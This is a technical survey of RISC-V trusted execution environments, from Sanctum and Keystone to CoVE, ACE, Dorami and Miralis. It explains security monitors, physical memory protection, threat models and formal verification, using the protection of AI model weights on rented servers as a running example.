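# RISC-V enclaves and confidential virtual machines, from Sanctum and Keystone to CoVE and ACE

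## What an enclave protects, and what RISC-V offers for building one

RISC-V is an open instruction set architecture, a published definition of the instructions a processor executes and the privileges each layer of software has. A non-profit organisation maintains the definition, and anyone may build a processor that follows it. Since 2016, universities and companies have used RISC-V to design enclaves and confidential virtual machines, which run a program without letting the computer's operating system read or alter it.

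A company that has trained a large AI model may want to run it on a rented server. The company can encrypt the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But the weights must be decrypted in memory before the processor can compute on them. The server's operator controls the operating system, which can read the memory of every program it hosts, so the operator can copy the weights without breaking into anything.

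Even if the operator is honest, an intruder who takes over the operating system gains the same powers. In *Sanctum*, Costan, Lebedev and Devadas (2016) counted more than 100 new vulnerabilities in Linux in each year from 2012 to 2014. They counted more than 40 a year in Xen, a hypervisor (a program that runs several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, on one computer). They saw little prospect of proving such code correct. Linux had over 17 million lines of code and Xen had 150,000, while verifying the 9,000 lines of seL4, a very small kernel, took 20 person-years.

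### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and evidence

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the isolation to hold. For a tenant on an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the firmware, the hypervisor, the host operating system and even the operator's staff, as Sahita, Patra and colleagues pointed out in *CoVE* (2023). Enclave designs try to reduce it to the processor and a few thousand lines of code.

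An enclave is a program and its memory, which hardware and a small trusted program isolate from the host operating system. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) extends this isolation to a whole virtual machine, including its guest operating system, and isolates it from the hypervisor. The literature also calls both "trusted execution environments" (TEEs).

Protecting a single process takes more programming work than protecting a virtual machine, but it puts less code inside the boundary. In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, a survey of the field, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) found that protecting a single process keeps the TCB small and usually runs fastest. But developers must adapt the program and work out which data needs protection, and a mistake there leaks data to the host. A virtual machine runs existing software unmodified,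 but it adds a complete guest operating system to the code inside the boundary. A model server, with all its libraries and drivers, probably fits better in a virtual machine.

The model's owner needs evidence that the remote machine provides this isolation. The trusted software therefore computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and data it loads. Attestation delivers a signed report of that hash to a remote party, here the owner, who sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the hash matches the expected value.

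Isolation cannot protect a program from exploitable bugs in its own code, and an operating system can always stop an enclave by switching off the machine. Michaud and colleagues say no TEE can protect against either.

### Four adversaries

Every design discussed here aims to defend against an attacker who completely controls the operating system or hypervisor. This attacker can change any unprotected memory, drop or replay messages to the enclave, and start malicious enclaves alongside it.

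Network cards, disk controllers and accelerators read and write main memory themselves through direct memory access (DMA), so a hostile device bypasses checks inside the processor core. Costan and colleagues recount how a malicious operating system defeated TXT, an earlier Intel technology, by directing a network card at a protected virtual machine's data. Intel then changed the memory controller to block such transfers selectively. In *CURE*, Bahmani, Brasser and colleagues (2020) assume that software alone can compromise devices already in the machine.

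An attacker who observes caches and timing learns about the enclave's memory indirectly. Processor cores share a cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the enclave run, and then times how long it takes to access that data again. Slow accesses show which entries the enclave displaced, and so roughly which addresses it used. Costan and colleagues cite attacks of this family that recovered AES and RSA encryption keys, and one that ran as JavaScript in a web page. A hostile operating system can also log the address of every page fault, which gives a coarser trace. Reconstructing billions of weights from such traces looks hard, so the key that decrypts the weights is a more likely target.

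Speculative execution makes this adversary stronger. Fast processors begin work before knowing whether they will need it, and the discarded work can leave traces in the caches. *Keystone* (Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that its system has no meaningful protection against attacks on speculation, and advises users to avoid out-of-order cores. This is a serious restriction for servers, which normally use such cores.

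A person with physical access can put probes on the wires between the processor and the memory chips, then read, alter or replay the data. Encryption prevents reading, but protecting against tampering and replay also requires integrity checks. The CoVE paper by Sahita and colleagues distinguishes attackers who use bus probes or voltage glitches from those who can open a chip and extract keys with a scanning electron microscope.

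Several designs, including those of Costan and colleagues and Bahmani and colleagues, leave physical attackers out of their threat models entirely. Ozga, Hunt and colleagues (2025) do the same in *ACE*, arguing that system builders can add known countermeasures, such as encrypted buses, without changing the trusted software. This exclusion matters a great deal to the company with the model, because the operator it distrusts also has the machine in its building.

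### Privilege modes, page tables and calls

A RISC-V hart (a hardware thread, in practice one processor core) runs in one privilege mode at any moment, and the mode determines which instructions and registers software may use. Applications run in user mode (U-mode) and the operating system in supervisor mode (S-mode). Firmware runs in machine mode (M-mode), which alone has unrestricted access to the machine. M-mode is also the only mode that every RISC-V chip must have, so the simplest chips implement just that one.

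The optional hypervisor extension turns supervisor mode (S-mode) into HS-mode, where a hypervisor or a host operating system runs. It also adds virtual supervisor mode (VS-mode) for a guest operating system and virtual user mode (VU-mode) for the guest's applications. HS-mode behaves like S-mode with extra instructions and registers for managing guests, so an operating system written for S-mode runs unmodified in either HS-mode or VS-mode. Confidential-VM designs depend on this compatibility to run existing systems with little change.

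Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor translates each one to a physical address through a page table, a map in memory that the operating system writes. The hypervisor extension adds a second table, normally controlled by the hypervisor, which translates the addresses that a guest system treats as physical into the machine's actual physical addresses.

Page tables cannot protect an enclave from the software that writes them, so a more privileged mode has to control a second check after address translation. Standard RISC-V provides this check through physical memory protection (PMP), a short list of registers in which M-mode sets the address ranges that lower modes may use.

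Software requests a service from a higher mode with the ECALL instruction. The caller first puts the service's number and any arguments into registers. ECALL then raises an exception, which makes the hart save the caller's position, switch to the higher mode and jump to an address that the higher mode set beforehand. This forced transfer is called a trap. The code at that address inspects the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns the hart to the lower mode with an MRET or SRET instruction.

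An application's ECALL goes to the operating system if M-mode has delegated such calls, and an operating system's ECALL goes to M-mode, according to *Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains*, a RISC-V International white paper by Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025). In either case, the caller cannot choose where execution continues, so it cannot jump past the checks.

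### A software monitor in place of microcode

Intel introduced the best-known enclave technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), in 2015. SGX enforces its rules through circuits and microcode, a low-level program that Intel writes and places inside the processor. Costan and colleagues analysed SGX and concluded that nobody except Intel could reason about its security, because the public documents leave out significant details. Customers also could not change Intel's design. In the first version, all the enclaves on a machine shared about 128 MB of protected memory, a tiny fraction of what a large model's weights occupy, and a running enclave could not grow.

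RISC-V lets ordinary programmers write code for a layer with comparable authority. Lee and colleagues built Keystone on M-mode because a platform provider can program it and because it controls which interrupts and exceptions reach the lower modes. M-mode also controls their access to memory through PMP. Lee and colleagues rejected a trusted hypervisor because it mixes security with the unrelated work of virtualization.

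A small M-mode program, the security monitor, can therefore take over the work of SGX's microcode by creating isolated workloads, switching harts into and out of them, and destroying them. The untrusted operating system still allocates memory and processor time. The monitor stays short because it only has to check those decisions and write them into the hardware. Sanctum's monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of C++. Keystone adds about 1,600 lines of monitor code, within a total software TCB of 12,000 to 15,000 lines for a protected application, and ACE's monitor has about 8,000 lines of Rust. Monitors of this size are plausible candidates for formal proof, given that seL4's 9,000 lines have been verified.

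Software is also easier to repair. *Sanctorum*, which describes a monitor for machines such as Sanctum and Keystone, notes that engineers can replace or patch a monitor as needed. But a dishonest operator can also install a doctored one. Sanctum therefore includes a routine in the chip's read-only memory that hashes the monitor at every boot, so that a remote party can tell which monitor is running.

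Running trusted code in M-mode is risky because any bug there threatens all the software above it, and the monitor often shares the mode with other firmware. Bahmani and colleagues assume that this firmware may contain exploitable memory errors even when secure boot has verified that it is unaltered. Programming M-mode also cannot make up for missing hardware. Keystone needs a trusted boot process, a source of randomness, and a device-specific secret key that only the boot process can access.

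### Six designs compared

Sanctum came from MIT, Keystone from the University of California, Berkeley, and CURE from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Feng, Lu and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described Penglai's memory protection in *Scalable Memory Protection in the PENGLAI Enclave* (2021). They designed it for cloud services that start thousands of short-lived enclaves. CoVE, the draft RISC-V interface for confidential VMs, began with a proposal that Ravi Sahita presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference in 2022. ACE is IBM's confidential-VM system for embedded computers. In *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) observe that RISC-V designs have in common a root of trust, a core with memory isolation and a security monitor. The designs differ mostly in what they add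 to those parts.

Broader protection has generally required new hardware. Keystone and ACE run on existing chips, but both need additional hardware to defend against some of the adversaries. The table gives conference years for the first four designs (Keystone and CURE circulated as preprints a year earlier) and the year of first public description for CoVE and ACE. All six designs address hostile system software, so the last column covers the other three adversaries.

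| Design | Unit protected | Hardware changes needed | Other adversaries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctum (2016) | A user-mode program | Small circuits around the core and cache, and a DMA filter at the memory controller | Devices; cache and page-fault observers. Excludes physical access |
| Keystone (2020) | A program with its own supervisor-mode runtime | None to the processor; uses PMP | Cache observers and physical access through optional plugins on suitable chips. Devices with DMA need extra hardware |
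| Penglai (2021) | A program, typically short-lived | Guarded Page Table, Mountable Merkle Tree (a tree of hashes over memory) and cache-line locking | Physical access to memory, through encryption and integrity checks on up to 512 GB |
| CURE (2021) | Part of a privilege level, a user program, or a kernel with its programs | Changes to the cores, system bus and shared cache | Devices; cache observers. Excludes physical access |
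| CoVE (from 2022) | A whole virtual machine | In the full design, a hardware-checked table of memory ownership and matching checks on devices | Threat model lists all three; memory encryption is left to the chip maker |
| ACE (from 2023) | A whole virtual machine | None beyond standard parts: hypervisor extension, PMP, and IOPMP (a rule-based check on device accesses) | Devices, if the chip has IOPMP; the test board had none. Assumes that context switches clear cache traces. Excludes physical access |

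## The security monitor in machine mode

The main example here is Keystone's security monitor, because it runs on unmodified RISC-V chips and several later projects test it or build on it. Sanctum's monitor, which *Sanctorum* describes, does the same job on modified hardware but handles some steps differently.

### Taking control at boot

A RISC-V hart starts in M-mode after a reset (*LIRA-V*, 2021), so M-mode code runs before any operating system. In Keystone, a root of trust acts first, either as a tamper-proof boot program or as a dedicated circuit. It hashes the monitor's image, generates a fresh signing key and stores the key in the monitor's private memory. It then signs the hash and the public half of the key with a secret held in the hardware, so that a remote party can later identify the monitor. Lee and colleagues simulated this process in their prototype with a modified bootloader.

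The monitor then protects itself with PMP. Each PMP entry covers one address range, and where entries overlap, the lowest-numbered one takes priority. Keystone's monitor uses the first entry to cover its own code, stack and keys with every permission off, and the last entry to cover all of memory with every permission on. The operating system can therefore use any memory that no earlier entry blocks, and it boots much as it would on an ordinary machine.

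The monitor controls which traps it handles. A trap goes to M-mode unless M-mode has set a bit that sends it directly to supervisor mode. While an enclave runs, Keystone's monitor sets these bits so that the enclave handles exceptions such as its own page faults. The host does not receive those faults, so it cannot log their addresses. The monitor still handles the timer interrupt, because otherwise an enclave could occupy a hart indefinitely.

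A hostile operating system may send an interrupt to a hart that is running an enclave. If the hart jumped straight to the operating system's handler, that handler would run with the enclave's memory permissions. *Sanctorum* explains that the monitor therefore has to receive the interrupt first, take the hart away from the enclave, and only then pass the interrupt on.

### What the monitor decides and what it leaves to the host

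The operating system allocates memory and processor time, and the monitor only checks its choices. For example, the monitor rejects a new enclave whose memory overlaps another enclave or the monitor itself. The monitor needs no scheduler, memory allocator or device drivers of its own.

The operating system can still starve or destroy an enclave, but it must not be able to change the enclave's resources without its consent. If it could withdraw one page from a running enclave, it could wait for the resulting fault and learn when the enclave used that page. Sanctum's monitor therefore transfers memory and other resources in three steps: the current owner blocks the resource, the operating system has the monitor clean it, and the new owner accepts it. An optional Keystone extension can enlarge a running enclave. The enclave requests memory from the operating system, which picks pages next to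 the existing region, and the monitor extends the boundary.

The table sets out the main calls of both monitors. The host makes most of them, and the enclave makes those marked "enclave".

| Step | Keystone | Sanctum |
|---|---|---|
| Build the enclave | `create` | `create_enclave`, `allocate_page_table`, `load_page`, `create_thread` |
| Fix the measurement | Part of `create` | `init_enclave` |
| Start running | `run` | `enter_enclave` |
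| Leave voluntarily | `stop` to pause, `exit` to finish (enclave) | `exit_enclave` (enclave) |
| Continue after an interruption | `resume` | `enter_enclave` |
| Request a signed report | `attest` (enclave) | Message to a special signing enclave (enclave) |
| Destroy | `destroy` | `delete_enclave` |

Keystone's monitor also supplies random numbers to enclaves. On a multicore machine, several harts may call the monitor at once. Sanctum's monitor locks the data structures each call needs, and a call that conflicts with another fails, so the caller must retry.

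### The life of one enclave

A program on the host requests an enclave from the operating system. The operating system finds a contiguous stretch of physical memory, copies in the enclave's code, builds its first page tables and calls `create`. The monitor checks the region for overlaps and adds a PMP entry that denies all access to it. Each hart has its own PMP registers, so the monitor also interrupts the other harts, and the copy of the monitor running on each one adds the same entry.

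**Measurement.** The operating system loaded the enclave, so the monitor cannot rely on its contents being correct. It walks the page tables to check that there are no invalid mappings and that no two virtual addresses map to the same physical page. It then hashes each page's contents and virtual address, along with the enclave's configuration. The hash leaves out physical addresses because the operating system may load the same program at different ones on different runs.

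Sanctum's monitor does more of the loading itself, copying each page into the enclave at the operating system's request and adding each operation to a running hash. It requires pages to be loaded in ascending physical order, which ensures with little computation that no page appears twice. The `init_enclave` call then finalizes the hash, after which the host can no longer change the enclave through the monitor's calls.

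Hashing dominates Keystone's start-up time. Lee and colleagues measured about 2 million cycles per page on a four-core SiFive chip running at 1 GHz with unoptimised hashing software. At that rate, hashing a gigabyte of ordinary 4 KB pages would take nearly nine minutes. Better software or a hashing circuit would make this much faster, but the owner of a large model would still do better to hash only the server program and send the encrypted weights afterwards.

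**Entry.** On `run`, the monitor switches on the permissions in the enclave's PMP entry and switches off those in the operating system's catch-all entry. The hart can now reach only the enclave's memory and a buffer that the enclave shares with the host. These changes affect only the hart that enters the enclave, so the monitor doesn't need to interrupt the others. The monitor then replaces the host's register contents with the enclave's and jumps to the enclave's entry point.

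When the timer interrupts an enclave, the hart traps to the monitor, which saves the enclave's registers in protected memory. The monitor flushes the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations, because a stale entry could let the host bypass the new PMP settings. It then reverses the permissions and returns to the operating system. A switch between host and enclave takes 1,800 to 2,600 cycles, depending on the processor. On Sanctum, the monitor also empties the core's private caches before returning the core to the operating system.

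Keystone's `resume` call restores a stopped enclave's saved registers, and the enclave continues from where it left off. Sanctum's monitor instead restarts the interrupted thread at its fixed entry point, with a flag showing that an interruption occurred. The enclave's own code can then load the saved state and continue.

On a `destroy` call, Keystone's monitor overwrites the enclave's memory, at 4,000 to 11,000 cycles per page, before returning it to the operating system. It also frees the enclave's PMP entry and deletes its records of the enclave, and the other harts update their PMP entries. Sanctum's monitor refuses to delete an enclave while any of its threads is running on a core. After deletion, it requires that the host has each resource cleaned before anyone else can use it.

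The measurement describes only the enclave's initial state, so the hash stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the enclave's program. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) extends Keystone's monitor to catch some of these attacks. Whenever the enclave hands control back, the monitor records hardware event counts, such as the number of branches taken. A second enclave checks whether any legitimate path through the program could have produced those counts. The monitor unlocks the buffer shared with the host only if the check succeeds. The method worked well on short stretches of code but missed many violations on long, complex ones unless the developers added more measurement points.

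### The runtime inside a Keystone enclave

A Keystone enclave consists of a user-mode application and a small supervisor-mode kernel, which Lee and colleagues call the runtime. Each enclave has its own runtime, which manages the enclave's page tables, handles its faults and communicates with the monitor. The application's security depends on its runtime, but a bug in one enclave's runtime does not expose another enclave. The runtime has the same privilege level as the host's operating system, but a bug in it should not expose the host either, because PMP confines the runtime to its own region of memory.

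Lee and colleagues wrote a runtime called Eyrie, which has about 1,800 lines of code at its smallest and 3,600 with all its options. They also ported seL4, a formally verified kernel, by changing 290 lines. The port passed seL4's test suite inside an enclave with an average slowdown of less than 1%.

Enclave programs need files and network connections, which only the host can provide. When an application makes a system call for either, Eyrie copies the request into the shared buffer. An ordinary program on the host carries it out, and Eyrie copies the result back. The host can return false results, such as a wrong length or address, so Eyrie and the application must check them. Eyrie handles some calls itself, including requests for more memory from the enclave's own supply.

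Keystone slows input and output much more than computation. It stayed within about 1% of ordinary Linux on processor and memory benchmarks, excluding the time to create and destroy the enclave. File reads lost about 41% of their throughput on average and writes about 36%, largely because the data is copied an extra time. Across nine neural networks, the largest with 36.5 million parameters, the worst slowdown was 7.35%. It occurred on a network with 910 layers, because every layer requested memory and Eyrie handled those requests more slowly than Linux. Keystone also ran all of an enclave's threads on a single core, which was a bigger limitation for serving large models.

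### How much code the tenant has to trust

Published sizes for the same monitor differ widely, depending on which code they include. The figure of 1,600 lines for Keystone covers only the code that manages enclaves. Keystone's original prototype had about 10,700 lines in M-mode, including 4,000 for cryptography and 4,700 for booting, trap handling and utilities. Sanctum's monitor has 5,785 lines in total, but only 1,011 without the hash function, standard library routines, boot code and processor-specific code.

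Kuhne, Volos and Shinde (2024), in *Dorami*, compared the released source code of four monitors. They counted 8,401 lines for Keystone, 5,092 for Sanctum and 10,232 for Penglai. The number of calls also matters, because each one gives an attacker another way to send bad input. Keystone's monitor accepted 10 calls from supervisor mode, Sanctum's 31 and Penglai's 19.

Monitors also grow as people add features to them. In March 2026, Wilde and colleagues pointed out that no RISC-V design let an owner update an enclave's software, or move the enclave to another machine, while securely keeping its saved data. Their toolkit, Keyfort, adds these functions and a trusted clock to Keystone's monitor in about 750 lines. The added code is nearly half the size of Keystone's original enclave-management code, and all of it runs with full privilege.

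### What researchers have proved, and what they assumed

Three research groups have applied formal proof to different layers: the design, the monitor's code and the PMP circuit.

The proof of the design came first. In 2017, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, defined the Trusted Abstract Platform, a mathematical model of an idealised enclave machine. The model includes an adversary whose powers the user of the model can adjust. They wanted to show that a remote owner can rely on an enclave to run the intended program, undisturbed and unobserved. They broke this goal into three properties:

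- Secure measurement means that the hash reliably identifies the enclave's initial state.
- Integrity means that the adversary can influence the enclave only through the inputs it accepts.
- Confidentiality means that the adversary learns nothing about the enclave's private state beyond what the model lets it observe.

Machine-checked proofs showed that the abstract platform has all three properties. The team then modelled SGX and Sanctum and proved that each refines the abstract platform, meaning that every behaviour of the detailed model corresponds to one the abstract platform allows. The three properties therefore carry over to both models. The result holds only for certain settings of the adversary. It also assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, so the proof does not cover leaks that the model omits. The work predates the 2018 public disclosure of speculative execution attacks.

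The proof also does not cover the code that runs on the machine. *Sanctorum* states that its monitor follows a verified specification but is not itself verified. *Cerberus* (2022) later extended the abstract platform so that several enclaves can share memory that none of them can change, proved that this sharing does not weaken the guarantees, and added the feature to Keystone. Enclaves serving the same model might use it to share one copy of the weights.

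*Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) works closer to the code. It presents Serval, a framework for building tools that run a program on symbols instead of particular numbers, so one run covers every possible input. A solver then looks for any input that breaks the specification. The method needs code without unbounded loops, and it suits monitors because each call to a monitor does a limited amount of work.

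Keystone had no formal specification, so the team wrote one from their understanding of the design and proved safety properties about it. They compared the specification with Keystone's code by hand and found two differences. Keystone let an enclave create other enclaves inside itself, which broke the rule that one enclave must not influence another's state. It also checked the page tables that the operating system supplied, a step the team considered unnecessary because PMP alone isolates the enclave. Keystone's developers accepted both points, forbade nested creation and removed the page-table check. The check may still have been useful for measurement, since *Sanctorum* requires a one-to-one mapping so that the hash describes what the monitor loaded.

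Serval's automated verifier also found a buffer overflow and an invalid shift operation in Keystone's very small monitor, in code that three of the monitor's calls use. The developers fixed both bugs. Serval did not prove Keystone's code correct.

The same team did produce a full proof for another enclave monitor, Komodo, which they ported from Arm to RISC-V. The RISC-V version is 2,310 lines long. They proved that the compiled program matches its specification, and that enclaves and the operating system cannot influence or observe each other except in permitted ways. The port and its proof took about four person-weeks, helped by the existing design and specification. This is good evidence that a monitor of Keystone's size could also be proved correct. But the port lacks attestation, and the proof does not cover side channels or concurrent calls on several harts.

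While testing on a SiFive board, Nelson and colleagues also found two faults in the processor. Its PMP check wrongly blocked some permitted accesses when software used large pages. The chip also ignored a setting that restricts access to performance counters, so even with a correct monitor, software at any privilege level could read them and use them to pass information covertly.

Cheang, Rasmussen and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying RISC-V Physical Memory Protection*, wrote the PMP rules as logical formulas and checked them against the circuit that decides each memory access in Rocket Chip, an open-source RISC-V processor. The circuit's source is only 48 lines long, and the proof ran in 41 seconds on a laptop-class machine. It confirmed that the highest-priority matching entry decides an access, and that an access partly outside that entry's range fails. It also confirmed that when no entry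 matches, M-mode gets full access and lower modes get none.

This proof covers one circuit in its default configuration and leaves out the TLB, the page-table walker, and the monitor's software. As Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, an access could bypass a new PMP rule if the TLB still held the old translation, so isolation also depends on the monitor flushing the TLB at the right moment. The proofs of the design, the code, and the circuit all support Keystone's approach, but they do not combine into a proof of the whole system.

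### Vendor firmware in the same mode

All these proofs concern the monitor and the hardware beneath it. But on most RISC-V machines, the monitor shares M-mode with firmware that starts the board, manages timers and handles routine requests from the operating system. Since any M-mode code can rewrite the PMP registers, one exploitable bug in the firmware gives an attacker access to every enclave on the machine, even if the monitor has no bugs.

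The usual firmware is OpenSBI, an open-source project with about 24,000 lines of C. Kuhne and colleagues found that it included code from eight vendors. They also sampled a RISC-V mailing list and found reports of, and fixes for, buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and missing checks. Adding OpenSBI brings the trusted code of a Keystone machine to 31,751 lines, about 20 times as many as for enclave management alone.

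Commercial firmware may be much larger, and customers often cannot inspect it. In *The Design and Implementation of a Virtual Firmware Monitor*, Castes, Costa and colleagues (2025) cite firmware for one Arm server processor with more than a million lines of C. They say vendors often supply firmware only as a binary file, and they expect the problem to worsen as RISC-V moves into servers. This is a strong objection for the company with the AI model, because the machines powerful enough to run its model are likely to have the most complicated firmware.

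Ordinary PMP cannot protect an enclave's memory from the firmware, because its rules normally do not apply to M-mode. The monitor can lock an entry so that it applies to M-mode, but the locked entry then applies to every mode until the next reset. If the monitor locked the firmware out of an enclave's memory, the enclave could not use that memory either.

Smepmp, a standard extension also known as enhanced PMP, removes this restriction. It supports separate rules for M-mode and the lower modes, and software can change the M-mode rules at runtime. The monitor can then deny M-mode access to the memory of enclaves and the operating system except when a task requires it. This stops an attacker from tricking buggy M-mode code into reading an enclave's data.

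Smepmp needs very little extra hardware. On a Rocket processor with 15 PMP entries, Kuhne and colleagues found that Smepmp used 0.04% more lookup tables, the basic logic elements of a programmable chip, than ordinary PMP. PMP itself added 3.3%. But Smepmp does not separate one piece of M-mode code from another, so firmware that an attacker controls can rewrite the PMP rules.

### Dorami and Miralis

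Dorami uses Smepmp to split M-mode into one compartment for the monitor and one for the firmware, and opens only one at a time. At boot, a trusted loader searches the firmware for instructions that could change the PMP registers or the address where traps arrive. If it finds any, the machine does not start. The firmware cannot add such instructions later because it cannot write to its code pages or execute its data pages. Every trap from the operating system or an enclave goes to the monitor first. The monitor passes routine requests to the firmware and exchanges only register values with it.

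Returning from the firmware to the monitor is the difficult part, because closing the firmware's compartment and opening the monitor's requires a write to the PMP registers. If the firmware contained a general instruction for this, an attacker could use it to open any memory. Kuhne and colleagues allow the firmware a single PMP write instruction, which can only write zero, and place it at the very end of the firmware's code. The write erases the entries that give the firmware access to its own memory. The hart then continues to the next address, which holds a small piece of monitor code covered by a different PMP entry. An attacker who jumps to the write instruction only loses access. If the attacker sets a timer to interrupt the switch, the hart cannot access the interrupt handler and hangs until someone resets the machine, so the attacker can stop the machine but learns nothing.

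Dorami cuts the trusted M-mode code from 31,751 lines to 10,657. It uses six PMP entries while running and needs a chip with at least nine, not counting those for enclaves. The team reports no large slowdown, but it measured this on a board with ordinary PMP and the M-mode restrictions off, because it could not obtain a production board with Smepmp. It expects the same speed with the restrictions on. The team tested the full mechanism separately, on an emulator and on processors implemented on FPGAs.

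Dorami also requires someone to remove the PMP and trap-address instructions from each platform's firmware. Castes and colleagues doubt that vendors will do this work. Their system, Miralis, runs the vendor's firmware unmodified in user mode. When the firmware tries to execute a privileged instruction, the hart traps to Miralis, which checks the request and imitates what the hardware would have done. The firmware behaves as if it were in M-mode but has no direct control over the PMP registers. Miralis does not need Smepmp, and it runs on boards already on sale.

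Imitating every operation this way could be slow. On a VisionFive 2, a small RISC-V computer, Linux trapped to the firmware about 5,500 times a second while booting. Five simple causes, such as reading the clock or setting a timer, accounted for 99.98% of these traps. Miralis handles those five itself, which leaves about one switch to the firmware per second. Castes and colleagues found no loss of performance on two hardware platforms compared with running the firmware normally. Newer processors that follow the RVA23 standard do these tasks in hardware, so they do not need the shortcut.

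Miralis has 6,200 lines of Rust, and a security monitor adds more. The team exhaustively checked 43% of Miralis against the official machine-readable specification of RISC-V, including all the code that emulates privileged instructions. They found and fixed 21 bugs during development. One had let the firmware overwrite PMP settings beyond its assigned entries, which Miralis is meant to prevent.

Miralis still requires some trust in the vendor. The firmware can access the operating system's memory until the operating system's boot program first takes control. Miralis also depends on the vendor having documented every special register accurately, because an undocumented one might let the firmware bypass the checks. Few chips can yet filter devices' memory accesses by rule, so Miralis prevents the firmware from using DMA by denying it access to the controls of any DMA-capable device.

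Castes and colleagues rewrote Keystone's monitor to run with Miralis and also adapted IBM's ACE monitor for confidential VMs. Their Keystone version keeps the original calls for creating, running and destroying enclaves, but does not yet support attestation. It can protect an enclave from the firmware, but a model's owner could not confirm this protection remotely before sending the key that decrypts the model's weights.

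## Physical memory protection, and where it runs out

Keystone, Dorami and Miralis enforce their boundaries with physical memory protection (PMP). The format of the PMP registers limits how many enclaves a machine can hold and where in memory they can sit.

### Registers and ranges

RISC-V International's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13* defines each PMP entry as an address register and an 8-bit configuration field. Three configuration bits permit reading (R), writing (W) and execution (X). A two-bit field, A, selects how the hart interprets the address register, and one bit, L, locks the entry. On a 64-bit processor, each configuration register holds the fields for eight entries, so M-mode can change the permissions of eight regions with one write.

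The address register holds bits 55 to 2 of a physical address, which is the address divided by four. PMP can therefore place a boundary at any multiple of four bytes in a space of up to 64 PiB.

| A | Name | Range covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | OFF | None |
| 1 | TOR (top of range) | From the address in the preceding entry's register up to, but not including, the address in this entry's register |
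| 2 | NA4 | Four bytes |
| 3 | NAPOT (naturally aligned power of two) | A power-of-two block of at least 8 bytes, starting at a multiple of its own size |

TOR can describe a range of any length, but it usually uses two entries because it takes its lower bound from the preceding entry's address register, even if that entry is OFF. For entry 0, the lower bound is zero. Adjacent ranges can share a boundary, so in an example from Keystone's documentation, the ranges 0–2048 and 2048–4096 need three entries rather than four.

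NAPOT encodes a block's start and size in one address register. The size depends on the number of consecutive 1 bits at the low end of the register. With none, the block is 8 bytes, and each 1 doubles it, so *k* ones give a block of 2^(*k*+3) bytes.

Keystone's monitor, for example, occupies the 2 MiB from 0x80000000 to 0x80200000. M-mode can work out the address value in three steps:

1. Divide the start address by four, which gives 0x20000000.
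2. Find the number of ones. Since 2 MiB is 2^21 bytes, *k* is 18, and eighteen 1 bits make 0x3FFFF.
3. Combine the two numbers, which gives 0x2003FFFF.

The configuration byte is 0x18, which selects NAPOT and clears every permission bit. To describe the same region with TOR, M-mode would write 0x20000000 to one address register and 0x20080000 to the next.

Some chips support only coarser boundaries. To find the limit, M-mode software switches entry 0 off, writes all ones to its address register and reads the register back. If the lowest bit that reads as 1 is bit *G*, the smallest region is 2^(*G*+2) bytes. On a chip that protects only whole 4 KB pages, *G* is 10.

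### Matching, locking and fences

For each memory access, the lowest-numbered entry that matches any of the bytes determines the outcome. That entry must cover all the bytes, or the access fails. If an entry covers only the four bytes from 0xC to 0xF, an eight-byte read starting at 0x8 fails, even if a later entry permits the whole range. A hart may split a misaligned write into several operations and check each one separately, so the permitted part of a write can reach memory even though the rest fails.

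If the matching PMP entry covers the whole access, its R, W and X bits apply to supervisor and user mode. If no entry matches, M-mode can still access the memory, but the lower modes cannot. An operating system on a chip with PMP therefore cannot access any memory until M-mode allows it, so Keystone's monitor sets up an entry for all of memory before it starts Linux.

PMP also applies when the hart reads page tables during address translation. These reads count as supervisor-mode accesses, so a hostile operating system cannot make the hart use a page table inside an enclave. M-mode can also make its own reads and writes with a lower mode's permissions, which lets a monitor copy data for a caller without accessing memory that the caller cannot access.

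Setting the L bit makes the hart ignore writes to the entry until the hart resets. If the entry uses TOR, the lock also covers the preceding address register, so that software cannot move the lower bound. A locked entry's permissions apply to M-mode as well as the lower modes, so only the Smepmp extension can deny M-mode access to memory that the lower modes may use. Keystone cannot lock its enclave entries because it changes them at every switch.

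After changing a PMP entry, M-mode must also clear old PMP results from the hart, because a processor with virtual memory may check PMP when it translates an address and cache the result in its TLB. M-mode clears them by executing the fence instruction SFENCE.VMA with register x0 as both operands, which applies the fence to all addresses and address spaces. Processors with the hypervisor extension may need further fences. A hart without virtual memory checks the PMP registers on every access and needs no fence.

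Caching the results of PMP checks in the TLB makes PMP fast, but only for regions that line up with pages. In *Developing security monitors on RISC-V*, Nelson and Wang (2019) tested this on SiFive's U54 core, which has just one TLB entry for pages that a PMP region covers only in part. Their program alternated 4,096 times between two addresses, each in its own PMP region. It caused two TLB misses when both regions were whole pages or when only one was 8 bytes long. When both were 8 bytes long, it caused 8,192 misses, one for every access. A later SiFive core, the U74, does not support regions that cover only part of a page. In practice, enclave boundaries therefore have to fall on page boundaries.

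### Keystone's layers

The table shows Keystone's entries on a chip that has eight of them and holds two enclaves.

| Entry | Region | Access while the operating system runs | Access while enclave 1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor | None | None |
| 1 | Enclave 1 | None | Full |
| 2 | Enclave 2 | None | None |
| 3–6 | Unused | – | – |
| 7 | All memory, or only the shared buffer while an enclave runs | Full, except where an earlier entry denies it | Full, but only to the buffer |

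When the hart enters enclave 1, the monitor opens PMP entry 1 and narrows entry 7 to the shared buffer. It reverses both changes when the hart leaves. While the enclave runs, no entry matches the operating system's memory, so the hart blocks the enclave from accessing it. Entry 2 stays closed throughout, so neither enclave 1 nor the operating system can read enclave 2's memory.

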